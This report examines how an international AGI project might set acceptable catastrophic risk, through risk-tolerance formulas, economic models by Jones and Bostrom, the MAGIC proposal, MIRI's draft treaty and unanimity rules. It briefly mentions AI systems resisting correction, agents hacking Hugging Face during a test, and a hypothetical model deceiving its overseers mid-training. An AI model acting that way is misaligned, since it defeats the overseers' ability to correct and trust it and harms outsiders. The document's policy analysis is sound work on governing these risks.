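# How an International AGI Project Would Decide What Risk to Accept: Unanimity, Majority and Technical-Board Rules

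## What an international AGI project would have to decide

In an international AGI project, so far hypothetical, several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Its advocates disagree about its purpose. Some want to end a race between companies and countries that they expect to go badly. Others want a group of mid-sized countries to own a leading AI system instead of renting one. Either way, the members would repeatedly have to decide whether the next system is safe enough to build or to use. They might well disagree, so they would need a rule for reaching a single decision. A wrong decision could harm people everywhere, including people with no say in the rule.

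### Training, deployment and catastrophe

AGI has no settled definition. A common one, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Developers train an AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, while a program adjusts those numbers to improve the network's outputs. The amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to the finished model's capability. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either inside the organisation that built it, for example to write code or run experiments, or outside it, through release to customers or the public.

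In this report, a catastrophe is irreversible harm to a large part of humanity: mass death, extinction, or permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Catastrophic risk is the probability of such an outcome. A capable system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never intended and resisting correction, or people might cause one by stealing or misusing a system.

A scaling decision is a decision to start or continue a larger training run, to use a new model inside the project, or to release it. Harm can occur before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, mentions the incident. It was far from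 a catastrophe, but it affected people outside the organisation running the test.

Borders offer little protection from AI risks because software can be copied across them in seconds, and governments have begun to acknowledge this. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, as "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. A country can refuse to buy a model or stop using one it has. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in November 2026 that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a switch might protect Barbados from a model misbehaving in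 its own banks, but it would not stop a system that escaped control in a data centre on another continent.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early design, proposed a single highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, which would put all of this risk in one place. Member states would enforce the monopoly through a moratorium on training runs above a set size anywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP per run, which leading developers now routinely exceed. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, would block anything larger. Governments would check each other's enforcement and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

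The three wanted control before and during training because they thought audits of finished models come too late. A system may improve rapidly during training, so overseers need to be able to stop the run. Some abilities become evident only after millions of people have used a model.

Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, then among the largest, and look for designs that are easier to interpret and have known limits. They would first try to build a model that matches existing capabilities and is provably safe. If they succeeded, the project would slowly expand to more capable models; otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Waiting is therefore MAGIC's default, meaning what happens when a proposed step doesn't get the approval it needs.

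Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who gives that approval. They name no voting rule for the members and no body to judge the proof. The project's early scientific results would have to be "verified" to pose no safety risks before release, and work on general-purpose systems could begin once the project's systems were "deemed" sufficiently safe, but the paper does not say who would make either judgment. It mentions a monitoring agency once, to ensure that the project follows the best safety techniques, but does not give it any power over whether to expand. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they are setting aside political feasibility and the legislation behind a moratorium, but they do not say the same about the project's internal decisions.

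A project that expanded only when it had a mathematical proof of safety would still need a voting rule, because a proof about an AI system would show only that the system has some stated property under stated assumptions. Someone would still have to judge whether that property rules out the harms that matter, and whether the assumptions hold outside the laboratory. Such a proof was also not close at hand. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that they lacked substantial empirical evidence for safer designs and described them as a theoretical possibility. A real project would more likely have to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system that is "safe enough" still carries some chance of disaster, and governments can differ over how much of a chance to accept.

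The membership plan makes this harder. Powerful states such as the US and China could champion MAGIC, and every other country would have a credible promise of entry, but security concerns might still limit who takes part in the most advanced research. Many members could then share responsibility for decisions based on evidence that only a few had seen.

By September 2026 one of the three, Miotti, was arguing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, instead of waiting for another warning shot. If the prohibition covered every developer, the members of a joint project would have nothing to vote on at that level of capability.

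Under other designs, the joint project would have no monopoly on frontier development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and computing capacity, on grounds of sovereignty and competitiveness. By its figures, the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so a mid-sized country acting alone must choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. The partners would pool computers, researchers and data to train their own frontier models, while American and Chinese developers continued their work. By contrast, proposals to manage AI risk through an international project generally put all frontier development inside it, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026),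 an overview by the research group Forethought. Forethought itself favours a US-led project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat.

For a cautious member, a vote to wait would achieve much more in MAGIC than in the bridge powers' project. MAGIC's vote would stop frontier development everywhere if the moratorium held, whereas the bridge powers' vote would stop only one of several developers.

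### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments discussed AI safety in the autumn of 2026, but nothing they agreed creates a joint project. A monopoly is hard to imagine without the US and China, which have so far agreed only to talk regularly. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the US in September, they agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

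Their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and disagreed about regulation. Donald Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump nonetheless announced the next day that the two had agreed to work out joint guardrails, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Their most specific understanding was that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead,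 which suggests little interest in sharing a laboratory with China.

Wider groups of countries have produced declarations. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted one saying that AI must stay under human control. That same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

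At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and on "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

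A joint project would have to decide both how dangerous a system is and how much danger to accept. Common tests would help governments agree on the first question but would not settle the second.

### How likely, and how much is acceptable

A risk estimate, *p*, is the probability of catastrophe that someone assigns to a particular scaling decision. A government's risk tolerance, *t*, is the highest probability at which it would approve that decision. The government votes yes when *p* ≤ *t* and no otherwise.

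Suppose governments A and B are considering the same training run, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. A would accept up to 1 in 500 and votes yes, while B would accept no more than 1 in 10,000 and votes no. They would vote the same way if both accepted a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, but A put the risk at 1 in 5,000 and B put it at 1 in 100. The votes alone therefore don't show whether the governments disagree about the probability of catastrophe or about how much risk to accept. This matters because further tests might bring their probability estimates together, but wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

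A government's risk tolerance also varies from one decision to the next, depending on the expected benefit. A government might accept more risk for a model likely to cure major diseases than for one that writes slightly better software.

### Three standards of adequate caution

A project could follow its voting rule exactly and still take too much risk. Judging whether the risk is too high requires a standard separate from the rule, and there are at least three candidates.

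The narrowest option considers only the members' own interests. Suppose the member states have one billion of the world's eight billion people, and a step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is one million deaths in the member states and eight million worldwide. Suppose the new system would also save two million lives through better medicine, all of them in the member states. Approving the step would then save a net one million lives in expectation among the members, but the world as a whole would lose a net six million.

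A broader standard counts everyone exposed to the risk, including people outside the member states and people not yet born. On those numbers, it forbids the step. The answer changes if the members share the medicine and every country benefits at the same rate, because 16 million lives saved would outweigh eight million expected deaths. Counting future people, however, favours waiting, because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a few years' delay would probably harm those generations much less. Philosophers dispute how much future people should count.

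From here on, adequate caution means approving a step only when its risk is justified for everyone exposed to it. The members would be imposing that risk on outsiders who never agreed to it and who might get little in return. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a related demand from Guterres, that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. But having a voice is different from having one's interests counted. A project of ten governments could give outsiders' lives full weight without giving outsiders a vote, and a project with 190 members could still outvote the countries with the most to lose.

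The third standard compares the project's choice with what would happen without it. Suppose a step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a rival developer is about to build an equally capable system with a 3% chance. If the project's success would persuade the rival to stop, going ahead cuts the total risk from 3% to 1%. If the rival would continue anyway, and the two dangers are independent, going ahead raises the total to nearly 4%. The comparison therefore depends on predicting how rivals will behave, and it matters most for a project without a monopoly, such as the bridge-power partnership. Under a moratorium that holds, the alternative to a risky step is to wait.

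The comparison also matters when deciding whether to have a project at all, since a project that falls short of the broader standard may still be safer than the race it replaces. But the comparison is easy to abuse as a test for individual steps, because a developer can defend almost any risk by pointing to a rival who would take a bigger one.

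## Why governments would tolerate different levels of risk

Two governments could study the same safety case, agree on the probability of catastrophe and still vote differently. One may expect to profit more from the new system, be more afraid that a rival will build it first, or care more about future generations. A short formula shows how much each difference would matter to a government that weighed its expected gains and losses consistently. Real governments are less consistent, but the formula helps identify which differences are behind a disagreement.

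### A formula for risk tolerance

Let *G* be a government's gain if a step succeeds, *L* its loss if the step ends in catastrophe, and *W* the value it puts on waiting instead. It measures all three in the same units, starting from its present position. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* on average. The government approves when this is at least *W*. Solving for *p* gives the highest risk it would accept, its risk tolerance:

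*t* = (*G* − *W*) / (*G* + *L*)

The numerator is how much better success now would be than waiting, and the denominator is how much better it would be than catastrophe. If waiting is worth as much as success, a government gains nothing by taking the risk, so its tolerance is zero.

Waiting is usually valuable because the project can vote again next year, perhaps with better evidence of safety. If *G* is 100, *L* is 900 and *W* is 90, the tolerance is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the government fears that a rival may build AGI first, *W* might drop to 50, which raises the tolerance to 50/1,000, or 5%. If *W* is still 90 but the government also counts the loss of future generations, so that *L* is 9,900, the tolerance falls to 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

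The result is especially sensitive to the value of waiting. Lowering *W* from 90 to 80 doubles the original 1% tolerance, while *L* would have to fall from 900 to 400 to have the same effect. Members of a project might therefore argue about how bad a catastrophe would be when they actually disagree about how much they would lose by waiting a year.

### Shares of the benefits and fear of rivals

A government's gain depends on its share of the benefits. If one member expected only half as much as the government in the first example, whether the step came now or later, its *G* would be 50 and its *W* 45. With the same potential loss of 900, it would tolerate a risk of about 0.5% instead of 1%. The country that hosts the computers and laboratories would probably expect more than a member that only buys access, and so would accept more risk. A binding promise to share the benefits would be fairer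 to the member that only buys access, but it would also make that member willing to accept more risk.

Rivals lower the value of waiting because a rival that finishes first may keep the benefits or cause the catastrophe itself. Suppose waiting lets a rival build the system with a 4% chance of catastrophe, and the government would gain 50 if the rival succeeded and lose 900 in a catastrophe. Waiting is then worth 0.96 × 50 − 0.04 × 900 = 12, and the government's tolerance rises to 8.8%. This calculation assumes that going ahead would stop the rival.

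How long the project would wait matters too. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American developers by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The economist Li Gan uses this estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, though Gan chose the settings to match a 12-month catch-up. If the one-year estimate is roughly right, a government might readily support a six-month wait and refuse a two-year one.

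If the members of a joint project divided the benefits in advance, they would no longer be competing with each other, and that could make a large difference to the risks they accept. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies compete for a prize while sharing the danger. Removing the contest, before changing anything else, closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated development in every case Gan reports, though the numbers are illustrative. Unless the project had a monopoly, it would still have to worry about competitors outside it.

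The value of waiting also depends on how much safety research can achieve in the meantime. In Gan's scenario of risk ceilings, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1%. With all available computing power, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, so the research needs at least 17 months. If it were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, more than the 30 that Gan allows before a rival takes the lead. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so governments that are optimistic about it will value waiting highly, while pessimistic ones may see little point in waiting.

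Gan also considers a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path while using spare capacity for more safety work. Gan estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research were only about 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example and is not a measurement. A government that accepted these figures would have a strong reason to wait if it could tolerate a year's delay.

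Some risk remains after a vote to wait. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A pause stops only the first, so if the project's current model is already dangerous, its members should include that danger in *W*.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones quantified a similar trade-off between benefit and risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction, and society chooses how many years to run it. Jones uses annual risks of 1% and 2% in his examples and describes these figures as completely made up.

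Whether to switch on the AI depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones uses about $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for the consumption, a ratio of roughly six. Each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10%, but the extinction risk causes a loss equivalent to six times the annual risk, as a share of consumption. At a 1% risk, the loss is 6%, which is smaller than the gain, so the AI is worth starting. At 2%, the loss is 12%, so society should never switch it on.

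As people grow richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption. If running the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop once this relative value has risen from six to ten. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. When γ is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

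Jones's second model is closer to a vote on a single step. The risk comes all at once, and if humanity survives, the benefits last. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in this model when the alternative is a world in which consumption grows 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
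|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even infinite consumption would only slightly raise the risk that the two more cautious societies accept, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do them. Longer lives would raise it much more. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the gain can be weighed directly against the loss. A government that mainly expects cures from AI might therefore accept several times as much risk as one that expects only growth.

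Jones's cutoffs are a special case of the tolerance formula. If *G* is welfare with AI, *W* is welfare without it, and extinction counts as zero (*L* = 0), the tolerance is 1 − *W*/*G*, which is Jones's equation.

Wealth matters for a similar reason. Jones expects people in poor countries to accept more risk for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the first model, with γ = 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2%, Americans would refuse to start the AI, but a country with half of American consumption would run it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. This assumes the country shares in the growth. A poor member with no firm claim on the benefits would have a small *G* and little reason to accept the risk.

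The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse. Many governments would care about this difference, and any that considered extinction worse would use a lower cutoff.

Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert an AI catastrophe, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). If such spending works, it makes waiting more attractive. The same paper objects that this kind of research assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. It instead examines what incentives such a system would have to help or harm them. A government that thought a misaligned system might leave people alive and reasonably well off would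 expect a smaller loss and tolerate more risk.

### People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and reaches a higher cutoff than any in the table above. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase average life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

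A launch with a 96% risk can look acceptable on average even though it would probably kill everyone for a small chance of extremely long lives. Bostrom presents the 97% figure as the result of a very simple first model, then adds complications. The most important for a joint project is time. Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% both compare launching now with never launching, but a project's members can usually vote again later.

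They would tolerate far less risk if they could delay the launch. Suppose people die at a steady rate of one in 40 a year until the launch, and one year of safety work would remove the extinction risk completely. Waiting that year would lose about 2.4% of the expected years of life, so the extinction risk they would accept to launch today would fall from 97% to about 2.4%. If the safety work removed only part of the risk, a year's wait would still be worthwhile on these assumptions if it reduced the risk by at least about 2.4 percentage points.

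In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and a low starting risk often favours launching at once. Very fast safety progress shortens the delay because the danger soon falls, but very slow progress can also shorten it because waiting achieves little. Under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A government that followed this advice might approve a training run at a level of risk it would not accept for releasing the model.

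Giving weight to future people usually lowers the tolerance for risk, as in the example where *L* rose to 9,900. Jones finds the same when AI delivers infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives. With γ at 2, valuing the future more heavily cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would gain the extra years. This result again assumes that the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If future generations could have the same medicine after a short delay, they would lose little by waiting and would avoid much of the risk.

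Governments that think mainly of their own citizens, or of their own survival in office, may be less willing to wait for AGI to become safer. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Even a leader who would die in a catastrophe could therefore take more risk than is justified for everyone exposed to it.

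### Why public worry is not a threshold

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This pattern fits the idea that richer people have less to gain from a gamble, but only loosely, since Asia includes some very rich countries.

Americans are particularly uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

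None of these questions is about what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable. Someone may be very concerned because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they think even a tiny chance is too much. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs instead. Even specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that skilled forecasters and AI experts differ about tenfold on the probability.

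Governments also listen to companies and generals, not just voters, and they may worry about other countries more than poll respondents do. The US government resisted international rules in the same autumn that most Americans told pollsters AI development was too fast. Public opinion may influence how much risk a government will tolerate, but a poll is not enough to determine that level.

### Numerical limits in other industries and in AI

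Some regulators state how much risk they accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core, which can occur without killing anyone outside the plant, is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two limits for more direct harm. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

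AI developers mostly set limits by naming a capability, such as giving meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, and promising extra precautions once a model has it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises such wording as too vague to enforce consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Sound numbers may be hard to set. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as a common measure for misuse, but finds the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a number.

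Many organisations look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. They choose different baselines, so the same model can look safe to one and unsafe to another. Governments that judge a step against what their rivals are doing can disagree for the same reason.

A joint project would need a definite standard for acceptable risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a US government project define risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and that a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. An international project could do the same, but its members would first have to agree on the thresholds.

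In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that independent assessors estimate the existential risk each company poses, and that the government might then require it to stay below a threshold such as 1% per month. Averaged over the 730 hours in a month, that is about 14,000 times the hourly limit in aviation, for a far worse outcome. The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high".

It based the figure on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. In its example, rapid development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which careful regulation could reduce to about 40%. Spread across three companies and the whole period, that remaining risk averages roughly 1% per company per month. A 1% monthly limit would therefore still leave a terrible total risk of about 40%. The group would tighten the limit if China adopted similar regulation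 and relax it if China sped up.

The tolerance formula helps explain why this 1% is so far from the nuclear and aviation figures. When a regulator refuses to license a reactor, the country can usually get electricity elsewhere, and an airline can keep flying its old aircraft while engineers fix the new one. Waiting does little harm, so even a small risk justifies it. The AI Futures Project assumes that waiting too long would give China the lead. Its 1% is an estimate of what one country could manage during a race, and it doesn't follow that the risk would be justified for everyone exposed to it. A project whose members could stop the race should accept much less risk.

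### An illustrative project with nine members

To make the voting rules easier to compare, this section uses a hypothetical project of nine governments, with invented risk tolerances ranging from 0.1% to 10% per step. These tolerances are lower than many of Jones's and Bostrom's cutoffs because the members can wait and vote again. The table gives one set of values that would produce each tolerance, with *G* equal to 100 throughout.

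| Member | Loss from catastrophe (*L*) | Value of waiting (*W*) | Risk tolerance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4,900 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1,900 | 90 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 900 | 92 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 90 | 1% |
| 6 | 900 | 80 | 2% |
| 7 | 900 | 70 | 3% |
| 8 | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| 9 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

Members 1 to 3 are cautious because they count a larger loss, perhaps including future generations. Members 6 to 9 differ from Member 5 only in expecting less from waiting. Member 9 thinks a delay would lose the whole gain. Other values could produce the same tolerances. A real government's tolerance would change with each step, but here each member's stays fixed. If all nine agree that a step carries a 0.6% risk of catastrophe, Members 1, 2 and 3 vote against it and the other six vote in favour.

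## Unanimity: the most cautious member decides

Under a unanimity rule, a step goes ahead only if every member approves it. Suppose all nine governments in the example agree that a training run carries a 0.15% risk of catastrophe. Eight vote for it, but Member 1 accepts no more than 0.1% and votes against, so the run does not go ahead. A run with a 0.05% risk would pass, because even Member 1 could accept it. When the members share a risk estimate *p*, the project's limit is the lowest tolerance among them, so a step passes only when *p* ≤ min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the members' tolerances. If the other eight governments all accepted ten times as much risk, every result would be the same.

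A new member can lower the limit but can't raise it, provided the existing members' tolerances stay the same. A tenth government with a tolerance of 4% would leave the limit at 0.1%, while one with a tolerance of 0.05% would halve it. Larger projects are therefore likely to be stricter. If each government independently has a one in ten chance of tolerating less than 0.1%, a project with three members has a 27% chance of including at least one such government. With nine members the chance is 61%, and with twenty it is 88%. Founders could avoid a stricter limit by inviting only governments with tolerances similar to their own, so the choice of members partly determines how much risk the project accepts.

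Adding members may also make the existing members more cautious, because a rival that joins stops racing against the project and each member's share of the benefits shrinks.

### Waiting or carrying on

So far, this section has assumed that the project waits when its members disagree. If a run is already under way and stopping it requires everyone's consent, Member 9 decides instead, because it won't vote to stop until the risk exceeds 10%. The project's limit is then a hundred times higher, even though the rule is still unanimity.

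| Risk of catastrophe | Members in favour | Unanimity to proceed | Unanimity to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 to 9 | Goes ahead | Carries on |
| 0.6% | 4 to 9 | Waits | Carries on |
| 4% | 8 and 9 | Waits | Carries on |
| 12% | None | Waits | Stops |

For any risk above 0.1% and up to 10%, the default alone determines the outcome.

A project could adopt the bolder default unintentionally. Suppose the nine governments approve a six-month run when they put its risk at 0.08%. Two months in, tests suggest that the model is deceiving its overseers, and all nine now put the risk of continuing at 0.6%. Members 1 to 3 want to stop the run, and the other six want to continue. If the original approval covered the whole run, the six can block a stop and the run continues. If the members had to renew approval unanimously at each checkpoint, the run would stop at the next one. It would also stop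 if any single member could order a pause.

Unanimity has a similar effect on written risk limits. Suppose each member wants the limit to match its own tolerance, and any change needs everyone's consent. The members would cut a limit of 20% to 10%, where Member 9 would veto any further reduction. They would raise a limit of 0.01% to 0.1%, where Member 1 would veto any further increase. A limit first set anywhere between 0.1% and 10% would never change, so the members would have to get it right at the start.

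### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, contains vetoes that work in both directions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its members would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and vote on limits and exceptions, rather than run a joint project and decide together what to build.

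The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would oversee a technical body that proposes changes to the limits and coordinates inspections. The Council could take a "proactive" decision only by consensus, and without consensus nothing would change. Either government could also veto the technical body's decisions.

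For new training runs, these vetoes favour caution. A run in the monitored range can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. The technical body may make exceptions to the ban for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either government can veto these exceptions. Loosening the limits also requires both governments to agree.

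A veto has the opposite effect when the technical body wants to tighten a limit, because it lets the less cautious government decide. The body's Director-General can lower a training threshold immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it. If China wanted to keep the lower threshold and the US didn't, the US could block approval and the old threshold would return.

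The technical body can also pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause doesn't need a vote, which is a sensible protection against deadlock. However, the articles on the Council and on training don't exempt pauses from the general veto, so read literally, they would let the government hosting the run overrule a pause. Adding a sentence that exempts pauses would fix this.

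Deadlock over a computing limit becomes more dangerous with time, because a government that vetoed every reduction would in effect loosen the limit each year as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the unchanged limit could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. A single advance can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

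The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on better algorithms. It also starts with a low limit, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Starting low makes sense because a single veto can keep the initial limit in place.

Scher and colleagues want few governments on the Council because fewer vetoes make the agreement easier to change. Other countries could take part in some discussions and see sensitive information, but only Council members would decide. A country outside the Council that was more cautious than both the US and China would therefore have no veto, even though it would face the same risk.

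### Why governments might insist on a veto

A veto protects its holder from other people's decisions, but agreement takes longer when everyone has one. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), analyses this trade-off from the viewpoint of someone choosing a voting rule to live under. External costs are the harms this person expects from other people's decisions. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good agreements that never happen. Requiring more people to consent lowers external costs but raises decision costs, and the best rule is the one with the lowest total.

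Under unanimity, external costs are zero because anyone can block a decision that would harm them. But decision costs rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. Under a looser rule, the others can ignore someone who demands too much and find another supporter. When everyone must agree, the others need each person's consent, so anyone can gain by holding out. In a large group, agreement may become almost impossible.

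Buchanan and Tullock nonetheless expected people to insist on something close to unanimity wherever a collective decision could do them severe damage. Their example is a town that wants to rezone a piece of land and may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than an unwelcome building next door, so the argument seems to apply much more strongly to scaling decisions. In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that decision costs are the only rational reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

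Their argument assumes that people choosing a rule don't know which side of future votes they will be on, but the founders of an AGI project would have a fair idea. A government that feared a rival would expect to suffer most from delay, while one that gave great weight to future generations would expect to use its veto often. They would probably disagree about the voting rule for the same reasons they would later disagree about training runs.

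A veto also protects members only from what it can block. The political scientist Rae (1975) argued against Buchanan and Tullock, among others, that a universal right of consent is impossible and that people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. For example, if stopping the run with a 0.6% risk requires unanimity, the run continues and Members 1 to 3 face a danger they refused. If continuing requires unanimity instead, the run stops and Members 4 to 9 suffer a delay they refused. Neither default has everyone's consent, so the case for making the project wait rests on comparing the two harms. It is a good case, because the project can usually reverse a delay but can't reverse a catastrophe.

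If the project waits by default, unanimity does guarantee that it never takes a step whose risk a member has refused. That would make joining easier, especially for a government that expects the others to be bolder. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) gives the example of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore. Australia was the only developed country among the founders and didn't want to be outvoted, so the others accepted unanimity to get it to join.

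### Which organisations require unanimity

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 35% required unanimity, 45% gave each country one vote and decided by some form of majority, and 20% used weighted voting. The figures cover ordinary policy decisions by each organisation's highest body, so an organisation with a majority rule may still require unanimity for special matters.

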